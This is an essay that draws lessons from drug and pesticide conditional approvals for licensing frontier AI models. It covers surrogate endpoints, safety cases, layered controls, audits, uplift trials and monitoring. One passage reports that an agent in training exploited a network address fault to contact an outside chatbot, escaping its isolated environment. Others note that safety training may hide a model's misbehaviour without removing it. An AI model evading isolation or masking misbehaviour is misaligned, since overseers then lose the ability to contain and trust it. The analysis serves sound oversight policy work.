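In 2018 the FDA approved tecovirimat for smallpox under the Animal Rule. The drug had greatly improved survival in monkeys infected with the mpox virus and in rabbits infected with another relative of smallpox. Researchers later compared it with a placebo in 597 mpox patients in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and reported in 2024 that it did not make the patients' sores heal faster. Tecovirimat may still work against smallpox, which is far deadlier than mpox. But the monkeys were infected with the same species of virus as the patients, so the trial is a reason to be cautious about relying on animal results.

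### The plausible mechanism route

Some genetic diseases affect too few people for a trial. In 2025, doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby, KJ Muldoon, with a gene-editing therapy designed for his particular mutation. Later that year, the FDA's leaders outlined a route to approval for such therapies in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, as Faegre Drinker's *FDA publishes long awaited draft guidance on plausible mechanism framework* recounts. The agency issued draft guidance in February 2026.

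According to AABB's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance Establishing Framework for Individualized Gene Therapies* (2026), a company would first have to identify a specific genetic, cellular or molecular abnormality clearly linked to the disease. Its therapy would have to act directly on that abnormality or on the process through which it causes disease. The legal standard for approval would not change. AGG's *New Frontier*, a law firm's summary, explains that the company could meet that standard with evidence that the therapy reached its target, with biological measurements, and with comparisons to how the disease progresses without treatment.

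The route is not yet settled policy. The FDA's *Considerations for the use of the Plausible Mechanism Framework* (2026) is a draft marked "Not for implementation", and the FDA's accompanying notice says that even the final version will not bind the agency or anyone else. The draft discusses gene editing and RNA-based therapies, though its general ideas may apply more widely.

On 27 October the FDA added a second draft guidance, *Individualized Human Genome Editing Products* (2026), on applying for a licence and managing the product afterwards. It covers products with several variants that a company develops under a single application to begin human trials, according to RAPS's *FDA issues draft guidance on individualized gene editing products*. AI developers pose regulators a similar problem because they change their models repeatedly after release. A regulator can apply evidence from one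 variant to the next only if it knows which differences matter. Scientists can often work that out for a gene editor aimed at a known mutation, but usually not for a retrained AI model.

### What makes a surrogate valid

Heart attack survivors who have many irregular heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly, so in the 1980s doctors prescribed drugs that suppress those beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether this saved lives. It enrolled only patients whose irregular beats a drug had already suppressed, then randomly assigned them to continue the drug or take a placebo. Two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, improved the surrogate measure (irregular beats) but more than doubled the death rate. Within about ten months, 63 of 755 patients on these drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%).

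A simple formula shows how this can happen:

total effect on the outcome = a × b + c

Here a is the treatment's effect on the surrogate, b is how much changing the surrogate changes the outcome, and c is the treatment's effect through every other route. A trial that measures only the surrogate shows a. A correlation between surrogate and outcome does not show b, because something else may cause both. For instance, damaged heart muscle can cause both irregular heartbeats and death. No amount of data on untreated patients can show c, which in this trial was evidently large and harmful.

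In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed that a valid surrogate must capture the treatment's entire effect on the outcome, which means c in the formula must be zero. Few surrogates meet that standard exactly, so researchers collect many randomised trials that measured both the surrogate and the outcome, and check whether treatments that improved the surrogate more also improved the outcome more. The amount of HIV in the blood passed this kind of check, and the FDA now accepts it for ordinary approval. Even a surrogate with a good record may fail for a new type of drug, because the drug may have side effects that older ones lacked.

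### Aducanumab

People with Alzheimer's disease have clumps of a protein called amyloid in their brains. Biogen's drug aducanumab removes them, and brain scans can measure how much remains. The company ran two identically designed trials, each with about 1,600 patients, and stopped both in March 2019 when an interim analysis predicted failure.

Biogen then analysed a larger set of data from the same trials. In one, patients on the high dose declined 22% more slowly than those on placebo, a difference of 0.39 points on an 18-point scale. In the other, they declined slightly faster. The drug removed a lot of amyloid in both trials, so even in Biogen's own data, less amyloid did not reliably mean slower decline. About 35% of patients on the high dose developed brain swelling, usually without symptoms, compared with about 3% on placebo.

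In November 2020 the FDA asked its outside advisers whether the successful trial, on its own, provided strong evidence that the drug worked. One voted yes, eight voted no, and two were uncertain. The FDA also asked whether the trial could serve as the main evidence of effectiveness given all the other evidence. Ten voted no and one was uncertain. The advisers did not vote on amyloid as a surrogate, because the FDA had told them it was not using amyloid that way.

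In June 2021 the FDA granted aducanumab accelerated approval because it judged that removing amyloid was reasonably likely to benefit patients. Three advisers resigned. The FDA gave Biogen until 2030 to report on a confirmatory trial. In 2022 Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans, decided to pay for the drug only for patients in trials, and few people took it. In January 2024 Biogen announced that it would stop selling aducanumab and end the confirmatory trial, citing its business priorities rather than the drug's safety or effectiveness. The trial therefore never established whether the drug benefited patients.

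Defenders of aducanumab's approval can point to lecanemab, another drug that removes amyloid. In a large trial, it slowed decline by 27%, or 0.45 points on the same scale, and it received ordinary approval in 2023. Amyloid may be a better surrogate than aducanumab's critics thought, at least for some drugs. But the FDA adopted amyloid as a surrogate only after the direct evidence proved disappointing, and it didn't ask its advisers whether removing amyloid was likely to slow decline. A regulator should name the surrogate, and the evidence for it, before seeing the trial results.

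### Nanosilver

US pesticide law allows the EPA to register a pesticide conditionally when the company has not had enough time to produce required data. For a new active ingredient, the EPA must find that using it in the meantime will not cause unreasonable harm and is in the public interest. The registration should last only for the time reasonably needed to produce the data.

In 2011 the EPA conditionally registered a product from the Swiss company HeiQ that uses tiny silver particles to kill bacteria in textiles. The agency lacked studies of how much silver would come off the cloth and in what form, and of how repeated exposure to the product would affect health. It estimated the risks from data on other silver particles and gave HeiQ four years to supply the missing studies.

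The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued. Part of the dispute was about a margin of exposure, which is the dose that caused no visible harm in animals divided by the dose people are likely to receive. The EPA's rule required protective measures if the margin was 1,000 or less. The agency calculated a margin of exactly 1,000 for toddlers exposed to coated textiles through the mouth and skin, but concluded that no measures were necessary. In 2013 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned that part of the decision because the EPA had broken its own rule. The court let the agency base its estimates on toddlers rather than infants.

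In a second case, the EPA conditionally registered a nanosilver product for plastics and textiles in 2015. The agency reasoned that manufacturers would switch to it from older silver pesticides, which use more silver, so less silver would reach the environment. The Ninth Circuit cancelled the registration in 2017 because the EPA had no substantial evidence that manufacturers would switch, or that they would not also add nanosilver to products that had contained no silver before.

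GAO examined conditional registrations generally in 2013 and found that the EPA could not reliably count them. Staff had marked registrations as conditional when they needed only a minor change, such as a new product label, and the database did not let staff remove that status after a company had supplied its data. The EPA also could not reliably track whether companies had submitted required data on time, and an agency cannot enforce its deadlines without that information.

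### Surrogates for the safety of an AI model

All evidence available before a model's release is indirect, because the outcome of interest is what people and the model will do afterwards. Developers mostly rely on four measures.

| Measure | Outcome it stands for | How the two can come apart |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | Whether the model would help someone cause serious harm | A written test leaves out materials, laboratory skill and the user's other sources of help |
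| Expert red-teaming | What determined attackers would get out of the model | Attackers have more time, and a novice may need different help from an expert |
| Comparison with released models | How much harm the new model would add | The older models may be dangerous too, and small increases accumulate |
| Tests of safeguards | How much real misuse the safeguards would stop | Attackers adapt once they can practise on the safeguards |

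None of these surrogates has passed the check that HIV measurements passed. The check requires many models or safeguards for which researchers know both the test result and the harm that followed, and no such cases exist for biological weapons. Developers could come closer to this check with common harms such as fraud, by recording each safeguard's score before release, counting confirmed abuses afterwards, and seeing whether better scores went with less abuse. A good result might not hold for rare, skilled attackers, but a bad one would be a strong reason to distrust the same kind of test for biology.

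Safety training could fail in the same way as the drugs in the heart trial, which removed irregular beats but left patients in danger. If a developer trains a model until it stops misbehaving in tests, the training may remove the visible misbehavior and leave the tendency behind it. A test score is more informative if the developer did not train against that test.

Comparison with released models can let risk accumulate, although it looks like the safest of the four because it concerns only the additional risk. If a regulator allows each new model to be 10% more dangerous than the last, the newest model after ten releases can be 1.1^10, or about 2.6, times as dangerous as the first. The FDA clears many medical devices by comparing them with earlier ones. In 2013, Brent Ardaugh, Stephen Graves and Rita Redberg traced these comparisons for a metal hip implant that its maker had recalled, and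 found a chain that included 95 devices and went back more than fifty years. Comparing every new model with one fixed reference model would prevent this accumulation.

The Animal Rule is a sensible guide for dangers that nobody may test directly. Evaluators who study biological weapons have to use harmless stand-ins, such as growing a safe organism with similar techniques. The second condition suggests using several different stand-ins, since a model may be weak at one by chance. The first condition is harder to satisfy, because researchers seldom understand why a model succeeds or fails. Removing dangerous biology from the training data, one of the current safeguards described in GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, is a partial exception. The missing training data provides a plausible mechanism for the model's failure, though a user could still paste the missing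 text into a request.

### Safety cases

A safety case combines such evidence into an argument. Its main claim might be that offering a model through its developer's servers for six months would not significantly raise the chance of a biological attack. Narrower claims, each supported by evidence, should together establish the main claim. A reader can then see which claim a piece of evidence supports and what would follow if that evidence turned out to be wrong.

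In *Safety Cases*, Joshua Clymer and colleagues (2024) distinguish several arguments a developer could make, including that the model cannot cause a catastrophe, that controls would stop it from causing one, and that it is trustworthy enough not to try. If tests cannot rule out biological uplift, the developer cannot use the first argument and has to rely mainly on controls.

Suppose the developer claims that filters, monitoring and account checks each stop 90% of dangerous attempts. If the three layers fail independently, one attempt in 1,000 gets through. If the same trick defeats all three, such as posing as a vaccine researcher with a stolen university account, it may be one in ten. The developer should therefore argue explicitly in its safety case that the layers are independent, and critics should challenge that claim first.

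Safety cases have failed in older industries. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people aboard died. An official review led by Charles Haddon-Cave found in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger that caused the fire, partly because the people preparing it assumed that an aircraft with some 30 years of service must be safe. They treated the document as paperwork to confirm what they already believed. A developer who intends to release a model is tempted to treat its safety case the same way.

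In September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring companies to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. That would move the argument from release to training, when the company still has the most freedom to change course. The initial guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of misaligned behaviour.

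### OpenAI's review stages

In a November 2026 document, OpenAI set out a process in which a model passes through three stages. The company reviews both the model and its safeguards before each move. The Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) describes the document in detail.

| Stage | Who uses the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, inside sealed-off computing environments | Isolation and monitoring |
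| Internal deployment | Staff, for their ordinary work | The model's alignment, filters and monitoring |
| External deployment | Customers and the public | The model's alignment, filters and investigation after the fact |

OpenAI relies on isolation during research because it does not think alignment alone can yet prevent harm. Before staff use the model for ordinary work, which gives it access to the internet, internal messages and source code, the company tests for particular failures, such as evading security restrictions. It also replays records of past programming work to see how the new model would behave. Before public release, it runs more evaluations and automated attacks and reviews monitoring alerts from internal use. Outsiders also test the most capable models. If the evidence falls short of its standards, OpenAI says it may pause training or withhold the release.

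The internal stage supplies evidence from real work, but employees don't represent the public well because few of them are trying to misuse the model. Monitoring also doesn't ensure that a problem is stopped quickly. On 20 September, an agent in training used a fault in the network's address system to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the work did not stop for two and a half hours.

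Companies decide the outcome of these reviews themselves, whereas a regulator decides whether to approve a drug. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees them.

### Terms for a conditional release

A hypothetical model answers nearly every written question about biology. Outside experts have tried for several weeks to bypass its safeguards and get dangerous help, and have failed, but nobody can rule out that the model would help a novice make a biological weapon.

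Two of the European tests for medicines would be useful before anyone drafts the terms of a conditional release. The developer should show that it can produce the missing evidence within a reasonable time, since otherwise the release is in effect permanent. It should also support its claims about the benefit, including any claim that the public will switch from less protected models to its well-protected one. The EPA made a similar assumption about nanosilver and lost in court.

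If the model passes, an authority might approve it on the following terms, in which the numbers are invented. The authority could be a regulator or, where no regulator has the power, the developer's own board acting under a published framework.

1. **Permitted uses.** Anyone may use the model through the developer's servers, except for a published list of laboratory work on dangerous pathogens. Biologists with a legitimate need for that work may apply separately. The developer may not publish the weights or let customers retrain the model.
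2. **Safeguards.** Filters check every biological request and answer, including those from products that other companies build on the model. Staff look for suspicious patterns across accounts. The filters must stop at least 99% of dangerous requests in monthly tests.
3. **Outside audit.** An auditor chosen by the authority can use the unfiltered model, inspect logs and interview staff, and publishes a report every three months.
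4. **Named study.** A randomised trial compares novices who have the unfiltered model with novices who have only the internet and a fixed older model, using harmless laboratory tasks. The model passes if the 95% confidence interval excludes an increase of more than five percentage points in the success rate.
5. **Deadline.** The trial starts recruiting before release, and the authority receives the results within five months.
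6. **Expiry.** Permission for biological uses ends after six months unless the authority renews it. The rest of the service continues.
7. **Triggers.** The developer must restrict all laboratory biology to vetted users within 24 hours if the filters fail a monthly test, if a general method of defeating them stays open for 72 hours, if monitoring stops for a day, or if the trial misses a milestone by two weeks.

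### How each term could fail

Users can evade the limit on permitted uses by presenting weapons work as vaccine research, or by splitting it into innocent-looking questions across several accounts. The developer can also make the limit meaningless by approving applicants in bulk until the exception covers almost everyone. The authority should control the list of forbidden work, and the developer should publish how many people it has approved for such work and why.

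Filters also block legitimate scientists, who complain and may leave, so the developer has a commercial reason to loosen the filters after the first test. The developer can also tune them to the testers' examples. The auditor should therefore secretly test the live service from ordinary-looking accounts. To show with 95% confidence that the filters miss fewer than 1% of dangerous requests, the auditor must send at least 299 such requests and find no misses.

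Auditors can get less access than a developer promised. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he would give outside evaluators "employee level" access, but according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the pilot programme is apparently much more restrictive. The pilot does bring in four outside organisations, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. A licence should list the systems and records the auditor may see, so that refusing access to any of them is a clear breach.

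In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) worry that audits could become box-ticking and that companies could shop for a favourable auditor. They recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between auditing and industry. They also want each finding to state its assumptions and lapse automatically when one stops being true. In the hypothetical licence, a finding about the filters would lapse when the developer changed the filters or the model. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment, with detailed reports at least quarterly and a clear route for escalating concerns. Without such a route, an auditor who finds a serious problem in the first week might have to wait three months to report it.

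The easiest way for a developer to make the study uninformative is to keep it small. With 20 novices in each group and two successes in each, the observed difference is zero, but the 95% interval extends roughly 19 percentage points either way. The developer could truthfully report "no significant uplift" from a trial that had almost no chance of finding any. The licence avoids this by requiring the interval to exclude a large increase. If about 10% of each group succeeds, that takes around 280 people per group, even when the observed difference is zero. A developer could also hide uplift by choosing tasks that are too hard for everyone or giving the comparison group too much help, so the auditor should approve the design before recruitment starts.

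A less obvious way to avoid finishing a trial is to replace the model. Biogen's confirmatory trial ended when the company gave up the drug. An AI developer could retire its model in the fifth month, release a slightly better one on the same terms with a new deadline, and repeat this indefinitely. The duty to finish the trial should therefore pass to the successor. No later model from the same developer should receive a conditional release for laboratory biology until the first trial's results are reported.

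Deadlines fail when officials extend or neglect them. Recruitment is often slow for legitimate reasons, and an official who has already allowed the release has little to gain from declaring it a failure. A public register listing each duty, its due date and the named official responsible would let outsiders see when a deadline is missed. GAO found that the EPA could not reliably identify its own missed deadlines.

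By the expiry date, universities and companies may depend on the model, and they will complain more loudly than people who fear an attack that has not happened. Translarna's long stay on the market suggests how hard it is to refuse renewal when people believe a product helps them. Refusal is more realistic if the expiry covers only one category of use, because the developer keeps the rest of its business. The authority should also have to publish its reasons for renewing, including what it has learned since the last decision.

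A trigger is useless if the developer can avoid noticing it. If the only trigger were "confirmed misuse", the developer could leave suspicious cases open for months, and confirmation might come only after an attack. The triggers above mostly concern failures that an auditor can observe before anyone is hurt. They can still produce false alarms, and a developer that fears a sudden restriction may press the auditor to call a serious fault minor. The licence should define each fault by a test that two auditors would score the same way, and should let the developer restore access as soon as it passes that test again.

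## Obtaining the missing evidence after release

The hypothetical licence works only if the developer finishes the trial and the trial can answer the question. The FDA has required similar studies from drug companies since 1992, so there is a long record of how many studies the companies finish, how late the studies run and what the results show.

### The record for cancer drugs

Most accelerated approvals are for cancer drugs. Each covers an indication, which is one specific use of a drug. Tibau, Cliff and colleagues (2025), in *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval*, followed 167 cancer indications that received accelerated approval from 1992 to 2022. By August 2024 they stood as follows:

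| Outcome | Indications | Median time since accelerated approval |
|---|---|---|
| Converted to ordinary approval | 102 (61%) | 3.10 years |
| Withdrawn | 31 (19%) | 3.83 years |
| Still open | 34 (20%) | No outcome yet |

The median of 3.1 years makes the process look faster than it is because it covers only the 102 indications that were converted and leaves out those that were withdrawn or are still waiting. About 51 of all 167 indications, or 31%, were converted within 3.1 years. Nine of the 31 withdrawals happened because no confirmatory data existed.

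Companies often miss the deadlines they agree with the FDA. *Timing of Confirmatory Trials for Drugs Granted Accelerated Approval* (Deshmukh, Kesselheim and Rome, 2023) examined 100 required trials that companies had finished or should have finished by September 2021. Of these, 54 were late, including 15 of the 16 for diseases other than cancer. Twenty-four were still unfinished, typically 1.8 years past the deadline. *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, a report by the US health department's internal watchdog (HHS OIG), found four applications with trials between 5 and 12 years overdue. It estimated that public insurance had spent more than $18 billion from 2018 to 2021 on drugs with overdue trials.

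Researchers disagree about whether confirmation is getting faster. Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond (2026), in *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway*, cite an analysis in which the average time to convert a cancer indication fell from 4.3 years in 1992–2013 to 2.3 years in 2014–2024. AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024) reports a study in which it rose from 1.6 to 3.6 years between 2013 and 2017. Part of the difference may arise because averages for recent approvals tend to leave out slow conversions. A drug approved in 2022, for example, is counted by 2024 only if it converted within two years. According to both sources, the FDA now gets failed drugs off the market much sooner.

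China began granting many approvals of this kind only recently. *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* (Du, Zhang and Yang, 2026) compares the two countries up to August 2025. It covers only cancer approvals that rested on single-arm trials, in which every patient receives the drug and there is no comparison group.

| | United States | China |
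|---|---|---|
| Approvals | 161 | 105 |
| Converted to ordinary approval | 71 (44%) | 25 (24%) |
| Still unverified | 67 (42%) | 78 (74%) |
| Withdrawn | 23 (14%) | 2 (2%) |
| Overdue, as a share of those still unverified | 18 (27%) | 4 (5%) |

China's low share of overdue studies does not show that it enforces deadlines better, because many of its approvals are too recent for the deadline to have passed. Its regulator also asks for less, which makes deadlines easier to meet. Among the 69 Chinese approvals with published reviews, 67 did not specify what outcome the confirmatory trial should measure, compared with 42 of 161 in the United States.

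### Whether confirmed drugs helped patients

Drugs often convert to ordinary approval without proof that they help people live longer or better. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* (Tibau, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) examined the confirmatory trials behind the 102 conversions. Only 34 showed that patients lived longer. Thirty-five trials reported on quality of life, and 14 of those found an improvement. Many of the others measured another surrogate, such as the time before a tumour grew, so the company had replaced one indirect measure with a somewhat better one.

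Some of these drugs may extend life even though their trials did not show it. Kaltenboeck and colleagues explain that patients in the comparison group often switch to the new drug when their cancer worsens, which shrinks the difference in survival. But the same report describes conversions that are harder to defend. The FDA gave Elevidys, a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, ordinary approval for children who could still walk, even though its confirmatory trial had missed its main goal.

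*Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) gives the best estimate of what early access achieved. It estimates that 178,708 people on Medicare received cancer drugs under accelerated approvals granted from 2012 to 2020, before the FDA had either converted the approval for that use to a regular one or withdrawn it. About 45% got a drug that turned out to extend life, and 17% got one for a use that was later withdrawn. Early access added an estimated 76,164 years of life, at an average cost to Medicare of about $263,000 per year. Three approvals, for melanoma and lung cancer, accounted for 68% of those years.

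The policy probably did a lot of good, but most of it came from a handful of drugs. A regulator could not have known in advance which ones, but finishing the studies could have shown sooner which of the others did not work.

### Why companies finish late

Some delays are nobody's fault. According to BioPharma Dive, the watchdog attributed delays to changes in the standard treatment, which can make a trial's design obsolete, and to one company selling a drug to another. Recruiting patients also becomes harder once they can get the drug without joining a trial.

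A company can also have a financial incentive to delay a confirmatory trial, and the incentive is strongest for the drugs most likely to fail. Suppose a drug earns $300 million a year under accelerated approval and has a 40% chance of failing its trial, after which sales would stop. Delaying the result by a year is then worth 0.4 × $300 million = $120 million to the company. If a successful trial would raise sales by $100 million a year, the delay also costs 0.6 × $100 million = $60 million. On average, the company still gains $60 million from the delay, before counting the money it saves on the trial.

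The evidence fits this but doesn't prove it. Tibau and colleagues found that the drugs with the largest benefits in their confirmatory trials were the quickest to convert to regular approval. Large effects take less time to detect, which would produce the same pattern even if every company worked as fast as it could. Either way, a long delay is a reason to doubt a drug. Sarepta, the maker of Elevidys, won accelerated approval for an earlier muscular dystrophy drug in 2016. Kaltenboeck and colleagues report that the company has missed the deadline for confirming the benefit and still sells the drug.

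The 2022 reform tried to change the timing by letting the FDA require that a trial be under way at approval. It also lets the agency set conditions for the trial. These "may include enrollment targets, the study protocol, and milestones", according to the law as quoted in FDA Law Blog's *When is a confirmatory trial underway or conducted with due diligence enough* (2025). Failure to meet them can be grounds for the faster withdrawal procedure, RAPS reports. Under the FDA's guidance, a trial counts as under way if it has a realistic completion date, is making progress towards it and has begun to enrol patients.

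Past experience supports starting confirmatory trials early. Drugs took a median of 2.78 years to convert to full approval when the trial was already running at the time of accelerated approval, and 5.59 years when it was not. The median times to withdrawal were 3.81 and 7.31 years, respectively. Companies that start early may be better organised in other ways, so the rule may not save that much time. It is also too soon to judge the reform by its results, since a drug approved in early 2023 would have reached the old median only in 2026.

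The rule can be difficult for small companies to meet. Stealth BioTherapeutics makes a drug for Barth syndrome, a genetic disease with fewer than 150 living patients in the United States. The company had planned to fund the confirmatory trial by selling a voucher for faster FDA review that it would receive on approval. The FDA approved the drug in September 2025 and let the company begin enrolment in early 2026. Frontier AI developers have a weaker claim to such an exception, because a trial costing a few million dollars is much cheaper than training a model.

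### Makena, 2011 to 2023

Makena was a hormone injection meant to prevent premature birth in women who had already had one premature baby. The FDA approved it in February 2011 because, in a trial from 1999 to 2002, women who took it were less likely to give birth before 37 weeks. The agency thought this was reasonably likely to mean fewer deaths and serious illnesses among newborns, and required a second trial to check.

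That trial ran from 2009 to 2018 and enrolled 1,708 women. According to *Progesterone supplementation does not PROLONG pregnancy in women at risk*, a commentary for doctors, 11.0% of the women on Makena gave birth before 35 weeks, compared with 11.5% of those on placebo. The trial showed no benefit for either the surrogate outcome used to approve the drug or the babies' health, which was the outcome that mattered.

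Removing Makena from the market still took years. In October 2019 an FDA advisory panel voted only 9 to 7 for withdrawal. The agency's drug centre formally proposed withdrawal in October 2020, and AMAG, Makena's owner at the time, asked for a hearing. The FDA granted the request ten months later, by which time Covis had bought AMAG, and held the hearing in October 2022. A new panel voted 15 to 0 that the second trial had not confirmed a benefit to babies, and 13 to 1, with one abstention, that the evidence did not show Makena prevented premature birth (Witten, 2023, *Presiding Officer's Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing and Providing Recommendations*). FDA leaders withdrew the approval in April 2023. Fortune (2023) reports that the agency had never before formally forced a drug with this kind of early approval off the market, because other companies had withdrawn theirs voluntarily.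 By then Makena had earned more than $1.5 billion, according to BioCentury's *Makena shows why FDA wants confirmatory trials started before accelerated approval* (2023).

Covis argued that the second trial might have missed a benefit for women at high risk, because the women in it had a lower risk of premature birth than those in the first. According to The Hospitalist, 36% of the participants came from Russia, 25% from Ukraine and only 23% from the United States. The FDA's drug centre looked for a high-risk group that benefited but found none in either trial.

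According to Pink Sheet's *AMAG's Makena*, an earlier owner of the drug blamed its approval for the shortage of American participants, saying that high-risk women were harder to recruit once they could get the drug from a doctor. This weakness in the trial, which Covis later used to defend Makena, therefore came partly from selling the drug before the trial was finished. FDA's *Briefing Materials Supporting CDER's Proposal to Withdraw Approval of Makena* (2022) argued that another placebo trial would be infeasible while the drug stayed approved.

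BioCentury cites Makena as a reason to start confirmatory trials before approval, but Makena's trial had started two years before approval. That was not enough, because most participants had not yet been recruited when sales began. A stricter rule would require the company to enroll most of the participants before approval, or at least those in the country where it wants to sell.

### Japan's expiry dates

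Since 2014 Japan has used a different rule for regenerative medicine (gene therapies and treatments made from living cells). A company can get approval if its product is safe enough and likely to work, but only for a fixed term of up to seven years. It must then apply again with better evidence, or the approval lapses without the regulator having to prove that the product has failed.

HeartSheet, Terumo's treatment for severe heart failure, is made of sheets of the patient's own muscle cells that surgeons place on the heart. Japan approved it in 2015 based on a trial with seven patients. It gave Terumo five years to collect more evidence and later added three. Terumo applied for full approval in 2023, and the 2015 approval remained in effect during the review. In July 2024 a government panel concluded that the follow-up data did not show that the product worked, and HeartSheet left the market.

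Collategene, a gene therapy from AnGes for leg ulcers caused by blocked arteries, received a five-year approval in 2019. The follow-up study did not reproduce the earlier results. AnGes withdrew its application for full approval in June 2024 and stopped selling the product. These were the first two products to reach the end of their time-limited approvals, and neither had been shown to work. By the end of 2024, no product had moved from a time-limited approval to a full one.

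The expiry date helped with removal. Each company needed a new approval to keep selling its product, so neither could stay on the market through a 30-month dispute like Makena's. The expiry date did much less to make the evidence faster or better. HeartSheet was available for nearly nine years, and its follow-up study compared treated patients with others without random assignment. *Nature*'s editors had warned in 2015 that Japan was making patients pay for what were really clinical trials. Without a good study, a short term only leads to a quick decision on poor evidence, and officials can extend the term when the study runs late.

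### Learning from driverless cars

Every trip a driverless car makes produces evidence about its safety, and its developer can count the crashes. How much driving would it take to show that such cars kill no more people than human drivers do?

Kalra and Paddock (2016) worked this out for RAND in *Driving to Safety*. In the United States, about 1.09 people died for every 100 million miles driven. Let r be the death rate per mile for driverless cars, and assume that deaths occur independently at a constant rate. The chance of no deaths in m miles is then e^(−rm). To rule out a rate as high as r with 95% confidence, that chance must be no more than 5%, so

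m = −ln(0.05) / r = 3.0 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

If self-driving cars covered 275 million miles without a death, that would show only that they were probably no deadlier than human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance, and a single death would increase the distance required. To estimate the cars' death rate to within 20%, a company would have to observe about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

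Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, has now covered about the first of these distances. The company found 82% fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers would have had over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) describes the analysis. This is strong statistical evidence because injuries are common. At the national rate that RAND used, 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, human drivers would injure about 208 people over that distance. A reduction of 82% would leave about 37, far too few to be luck. Doubts remain about the choice of comparable drivers and because Waymo did the analysis itself.

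We can learn little about deaths from the same mileage. At the human rate, we would expect only about three deaths over 270 million miles. If Waymo's cars had been in no fatal crashes, the 95% upper bound would be 1.11 deaths per 100 million miles, almost exactly the human rate. With two deaths, it would be 2.33. By the end of 2025, at least two people had died in crashes involving driverless Waymo cars, although in both cases another vehicle had hit the Waymo. Counting only deaths the Waymo caused would give the upper bound of 1.11, but the national rate includes deaths regardless of fault.

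Deaths have probably fallen along with injuries, since many of the same mistakes cause both. But software that is excellent at avoiding ordinary collisions could still make a rare, fatal error at high speed. The ratio of injuries to deaths among human drivers may not hold for a machine that fails in different ways.

An average can hide such a problem, as happened with freeways. On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had driven into a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide but continued to carry passengers on city streets. It says the incidents involved no collisions or injuries. The authorities learned of an important problem from incidents that an injury count would leave out, and they could act on it without disputing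 the 82%.

Harm from Waymo's cars is easier to study than harm from language models, because the cars record what happens around them and a crash usually leaves a damaged vehicle and a witness. When someone uses a language model to plan an attack, the conversation looks much like millions of others, and the harm may come months later somewhere else.

### What a confirmatory study of a model could be

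The nearest equivalent to a drug trial is a randomised uplift trial. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman, Mathiowetz et al., 2026) reports one of the largest so far. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks that together resembled the work of producing a virus from its genetic material. The researchers randomly assigned participants to two groups, one that could use only the internet and one that could also use leading language models.

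Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, as did five of the 76 without (6.6%), so the models made no measurable difference to the main result. But people with models did better on four of the five individual tasks. In cell culture, 68.8% of them succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that models raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

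A simple 95% interval for the main result runs from 8.8 percentage points worse with the models to 6.1 points better. The hypothetical licence required a trial that excluded an increase of more than five points, so this trial would narrowly fail. That seems right because, with so few successes in either group, the trial could not rule out that models nearly double a novice's chances.

Tests on a computer gave very different results. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang et al., 2026) found that novices with models were about four times as accurate on biology problems as novices with only the internet. The tasks and participants differed from those in the laboratory study, so subtracting one result from the other would not be meaningful. Still, the two results suggest that knowing the answer is a poor proxy for getting an experiment to work. A regulator who saw only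 the computer study would probably overestimate the danger from novices. With only the laboratory study, the regulator might miss how much a model could help someone who already had the practical skills.

Trials show what a model can do for volunteers, but a developer has to monitor actual users to find out what they do with it. The number of cases the developer catches depends on how good the monitoring is. An auditor can estimate the share it misses by planting disguised attempts at misuse. If the monitoring flags 120 of 200 planted attempts, it catches about 60%, so 30 confirmed real cases would suggest about 50 in total. The true figure could be higher, because real criminals may hide their misuse better than auditors do, but even a rough correction is more useful than the raw count.

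Incident reports add events that the developer's own logs do not contain, such as an attack that investigators trace to a model. State laws now set deadlines for reporting the most serious incidents. Like the reports on ephedra, incident reports rarely show how many people used the product without trouble or whether the product caused the harm. They are useful for discovering unexpected kinds of failure, but they don't give a reliable estimate of how often those failures happen.

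A developer can also test its own judgement by writing down a prediction before release. Suppose it predicts that its model will take a seriously unauthorised action in one of every 100,000 working sessions. It should then expect about ten such actions in a million sessions. If it sees 25, the prediction is almost certainly wrong, because a true rate of one in 100,000 would produce 25 or more only about once in 20,000 tries. The same calculation discredited Boeing's estimate for the 787 battery, but an AI developer could do it within days. The developer should lodge the prediction with an outside auditor before release, along with a definition of what counts, so that nobody can change them later.

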